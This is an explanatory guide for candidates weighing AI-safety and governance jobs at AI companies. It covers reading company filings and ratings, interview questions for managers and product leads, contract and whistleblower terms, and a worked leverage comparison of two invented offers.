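A candidate can find out a lot about a particular job in two or three weeks. It makes sense to read the company's documents first, because they show what to ask about. The candidate can then talk to four people, check the written terms and compare the job with the alternatives. Most of the conversations should wait until the company has made an offer. By then its staff have a reason to spend an hour talking, and the candidate is less likely to lose the offer by asking an awkward question.

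### Documents to read first

The framework takes about an hour to read. The candidate should search it for the job's title, the manager's title and the committees the job serves, and note what each is allowed to do. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plan to develop or release a model are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk other companies' AI already poses.

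The argument a Risk Report relies on affects who has to approve it, and the people drafting the report can influence that argument. This matters to a program manager who takes Risk Reports through review.

A company's system cards show the work done in the job, or at least in closely related jobs, and it helps to compare the last three. Someone applying to coordinate tests can look for tests that finished late or outside testers who ran out of time. Someone applying to edit the cards can look for a weakness that the company admits in all three, since the staff who reported it apparently could not get anyone to fix it.

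Anthropic also filed a share prospectus on 26 October 2026, before going public in November. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk section is almost 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. The description of the release process is more useful to a candidate. Sharma reports that a Frontier Red Team analyses each model's usefulness to cyberattackers before release, that the company decides case by case, and that a board committee helps oversee safety. An applicant for a job on election interference could ask whether any team must analyse each model's usefulness for election interference before release.

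A prospectus is better evidence than a careers page because a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors, but it is still vague where a candidate most needs detail. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, as saying he had seen no explicit rule requiring release decisions to go to the board. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the filing left the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society.

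The intended readers of a prospectus also affect what it includes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably because investors prefer a normal company. If so, a candidate should not treat the prospectus's failure to mention costly delays as evidence that there were none. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, so a job that gets its influence from briefing the trustees may have less influence than it seems to.

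OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed for an IPO confidentially in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and Sam Altman put the listing on hold in September (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The nearest substitute is an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that it explicitly authorizes the Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides, which suggests that a launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

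#### Outside ratings

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Their grades for governance and accountability were B, C, C- and D+, respectively. These grades describe whole companies, so a company with a B for governance could still ignore the person in a particular safeguards job.

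The recommendations and survey answers are more useful for judging a single job. The Index finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, so an applicant there could ask. The Index also finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. OpenAI said in the survey that it was still implementing its framework, whereas Anthropic said it had implemented most of its own. Someone applying to manage OpenAI's framework could ask which parts were missing in June and who is responsible for finishing them.

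Ratings go out of date quickly. OpenAI's survey answer named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of Safety Systems, and he left in July, the month the Index came out. 80,000 Hours recommends another rating site, AI Lab Watch, but according to the Index, that site was last updated in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

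### Four people to talk to

The candidate should talk to the future manager, a product lead who receives the team's advice, the last person who held the job, and someone who has left the company. 80,000 Hours warns that listening only to managers and colleagues gives a biased picture, though most of them will be honest.

Candidates are most likely to skip the product lead, who may be the most informative person to ask. Product leads know when they sent the safety team their plans and whether they changed anything afterwards. Candidates can ask the manager and the product lead separately about the same launch. If the manager remembers joining at the design stage and the product lead remembers a meeting the week before release, the team probably has less influence than the manager thinks.

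The last person to hold the job may still work at the company, and can explain how the job differed from its advert. If the post is new, the next best choice is whoever did the work before. A recruiter can arrange these conversations, but the candidate should find a former employee independently, because a recruiter will naturally suggest someone friendly to the company. The events a former employee saw deserve more weight than their opinion of the company.

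These ten questions cover most of what the leverage formula needs. The answers are invented.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was the last recommendation from this team that the company rejected? | "In June we wanted two more weeks on voice cloning. The product chief refused and wrote down why." | "Leadership is very aligned with us." |
| Which launch last moved or changed because of the team? | "File sharing went out without public links. That was our objection." | "We have input into everything." |
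| Who could have overruled you on that one? | "The chief operating officer, and nobody below her." | "We work by consensus." |
| When did you first hear about that launch? | "At the design review, eleven weeks before." | "People bring us in when it's relevant." |
| What happens if you haven't finished by the launch date? | "It waits. It waited four days in April." | "We always find a way." |
| Who sets this post's priorities and pay, and when did that last change? | "The head of safety, since February. Before that it was product." | "We're pretty flat here." |
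| When did another team last borrow your staff? | "Product took two people for five weeks. My boss had to agree." | "Everyone wears a lot of hats." |
| What happened to the last person who fought hard over a launch? | "He lost the argument and got promoted in the autumn." | "We hire pragmatic people." |
| What would you do if you couldn't fill this post? | "Skip reviews of minor updates, as we did last winter." | "We'd all pitch in." |
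| How did the job differ from its advert? | "I spent a third of my time on customer questionnaires." | "No two days are the same." |

Several of the strong answers describe disputes the team lost. They are strong because each includes an event, a date and a person with power, and someone else could confirm it. A weak answer may only mean that the manager is new or forgetful, so the candidate should ask again in a different way before drawing a conclusion. Managers who interview often will also have one good story ready, but asking about the case before that one usually gets a less rehearsed answer.

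Sharma suggests testing a safety commitment by asking about authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. The table covers authority well but money and consequences poorly. A candidate for a senior job could also ask whether anyone has worked out the cost of a 90-day delay, and what happened the last time a team skipped a review.

### Asking without seeking secrets

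Someone at the company can answer all of these questions without naming an unreleased model or sharing a test result or document. The candidate can say so at the start, ask only about products already on sale, and invite the other person to leave out the product's name. "Was it days or weeks?" is easier to answer than "What was the date?" Sending the questions in advance also gives a cautious manager time to check what they may discuss.

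Some people will still refuse to discuss a rejected recommendation. Staff at OpenAI may be cautious after the three dismissals, and employees of a newly listed company have to think about what could affect its share price. If 75% of managers in weak teams would refuse, compared with 60% in strong teams, a refusal would raise the chance that the team is weak only from 50% to 56%. These figures are guesses. Three more refusals from the same company would add little, because all four people may be following the same legal advice.

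A refusal to explain who can overrule the team is more worrying, because this is a matter of procedure and companies publish similar information in their frameworks. If nobody will answer even that question after the company has made an offer, the candidate should assume that the job carries no authority.

### What to get in writing

Few companies would put a right to block launches in an employment contract, and most contracts let the employer change an employee's duties anyway. A more realistic option is for the candidate to email the manager, "My understanding is that I'll join planning meetings for consumer launches and report to the head of safety", and ask for any corrections. The reply may not bind the company, but it shows what the manager was willing to confirm and gives the employee something to refer to if the job changes.

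The email should cover the scope of the job, the main manager, the number of staff and who can reassign them. For a senior post, it should also cover how often the person meets board directors and whether the chief executive has to be present. The candidate should compare the job title in the offer with the one in the advert, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

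#### Shares and criticism

Shares are often a large part of the pay, and employees usually earn them over several years. 80,000 Hours notes that this rewards people for staying and that some leave later than they think they should. The candidate should find out what happens to shares already earned if they resign, whether the company can cancel them or buy them back, and when they may sell. Keeping shares after leaving can also worry later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside testing organisations.

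A non-disparagement clause may appear only in the agreement people sign when they leave, so the candidate should ask to see the standard version of that document as well as the offer letter. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer uses such clauses unless both sides agree not to criticise each other. It said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports inside the company or to regulators. The Index accuses Meta of actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which it says undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

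#### Protection for reporting concerns

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who report dangers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would do so, but the bill, introduced in May 2025, was still in committee in June 2026. It would protect employees who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI staff from talking to the government.

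California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A framework or incident manager probably qualifies, but someone who writes rules on election content may not. The rules differ by state and country, so anyone who expects to need protection should pay an employment lawyer to read the contract before they sign.

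Company policies fill some of the gaps. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, adding more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help junior staff, who are often unsure what counts as one. But the reporting policy covers only what the scaling policy promises, and a separate internal policy covers other misconduct. A candidate should ask whom each policy protects, including whether it covers contractors and former employees, and whether a report can reach the board without passing through the person it is about. These protections make it safer to object but don't ensure that anyone will act on the objection.

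### Conditions and refusals

Candidates may be able to change the company a little before they join. *Potential employees have a unique lever*, an anonymous post by an employee of an AI company, argues that a company cares much more about someone's opinions once it has made them an offer. It advises candidates to wait for the offer, then politely explain what would make it easy to accept, such as a larger alignment team or an independent board. It says those who decline should tell the recruiter why, because the recruiter has to explain the failed hire to a manager. Those who accept can publicly praise whatever safety practice attracted them.

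The evidence is anecdotal. The anonymous employee has seen people win concessions, and recruiters have described how such requests affect strategy. The post also mentions that Google changed its sexual harassment rules and did not renew a Pentagon contract after staff protested, but mass protests by existing staff are much harder to ignore than one applicant.

The advice applies best to a researcher whom several companies want. The post acknowledges that the method works better the more the company wants the person, and it recommends becoming a world-class machine learning researcher or engineer if possible. A junior applicant for a policy job may be one of several good candidates. They will not get an independent board by asking for one, and if they decline the offer, the recruiter may just call the runner-up. Many refusals that give the same reason could still have an effect, so a short,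 specific explanation for declining is worth the five minutes it takes.

Junior applicants can get more by asking for things that the company can easily grant and that affect their own job, such as a standing invitation to planning meetings. The manager's response also shows how much authority they have. A manager who agrees the same day probably controls who attends, but if they have to ask the head of product, the head of product does.

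The anonymous employee had never heard of a company withdrawing an offer over such a request, but could not rule it out. The risk is probably higher for a junior applicant competing with many others, though still low if the request is modest. A manager who reacts badly to a polite question about meetings is also unlikely to welcome an objection to a launch.

### Comparing two offers

Suppose a candidate has two offers, both invented. The first is to be director of responsible deployment, advising on about 20 launches a year but signing off on none. The second is a junior post in another company's launch review team, covering about eight launches a year, none of which can go ahead until the review is finished. With the candidate's best guesses, in the order of the table below, the leverage formula gives:

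> Director: 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30 decisions changed a year
>
> Reviewer: 8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29 decisions changed a year

The best guesses are nearly equal, but the candidate is much less certain about some numbers than about others. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the rest at their best guesses.

| Unknown | Director: plausible range | Decisions changed | Reviewer: plausible range | Decisions changed |
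|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a year | 15 to 25 | 0.23 to 0.38 | 6 to 10 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Chance of hearing in time | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Chance of a serious concern | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Advantage over next-best hire | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.43 |

The director would change 0.02 decisions a year if every number took its worst value, and 1.92 if every number took its best. The reviewer would change 0.08 at worst and 0.72 at best. These extremes are unlikely, but the director's job is clearly riskier.

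The most important unknown is how often the director would hear about a launch while the plans can still change. It changes the result by 0.70, about twice as much as the next most important unknown, and is much easier to investigate than the advantage over the next-best hire. The two jobs are equal when the director hears about 29% of launches in time, so the candidate only needs a good idea of whether the real figure is above or below three in ten.

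If a product lead says that the director's team heard about each of the last three launches a week before release, the reviewer job looks better despite its title. If the team took part in designing all three, the director job looks much better. Three launches are a small sample, so asking about three more would be worthwhile.

The answer could also change if the director works on more important launches or if the second company lets executives waive the review. If each of the director's decisions matters twice as much as one of the reviewer's, the jobs are equal when the director hears about only 14% of launches in time. If executives waive the review for half the launches, the reviewer's figure falls to 0.14. The reviewer's job depends on a rule that stops launches, so the candidate should ask who can suspend that rule and when someone last did.

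### Deciding in advance when to leave

The best time to set conditions for leaving is before starting the job. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change a person's views through social pressure as well as good arguments, and that high pay makes it harder to leave. Someone who writes down beforehand what would count as failure can later judge the job by that standard, even if their feelings about the company have changed.

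Access and results need different review dates, because one year without a success is a poor reason to resign. Suppose the junior reviewer expects to see about one launch a year change after an objection, including successes the next-best hire would also have had. If such changes come at random, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first year even if the job is as good as they hoped. The chance of seeing none in two years is 14%.

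Problems with access show up sooner. If the company said the reviewer would hear about 90% of launches in time, the chance of hearing about two or fewer of the first five is less than 1%. The reviewer would know within about seven months that the description was wrong. They might write down conditions like these:

- After five launches, if I heard about two or fewer in time, I ask my manager for a specific change. If the next three are no better, I start looking for another job.
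- After one year, if I spend less than half my time on the work in the manager's email, I ask to have the old job back or leave.
- After two years, if I can't name a launch that changed because of me, I leave.
- If someone asks me to approve a safety claim I believe is false, or the company makes the review optional, I reconsider straight away.

The second condition matters because jobs can change gradually. 80,000 Hours advises people to notice when their role no longer has the effect they wanted, and to avoid depending on the job financially or psychologically. That means keeping enough savings to cover a job search and staying close to people whose income does not depend on the company. One of them should have a copy of the conditions and the review dates, but no confidential information.

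The dates should not depend on when shares vest, because another batch will usually be a few months away. Someone who might wait for a batch should decide beforehand how long they would wait and how much money would justify waiting. The fourth condition should have no waiting period.
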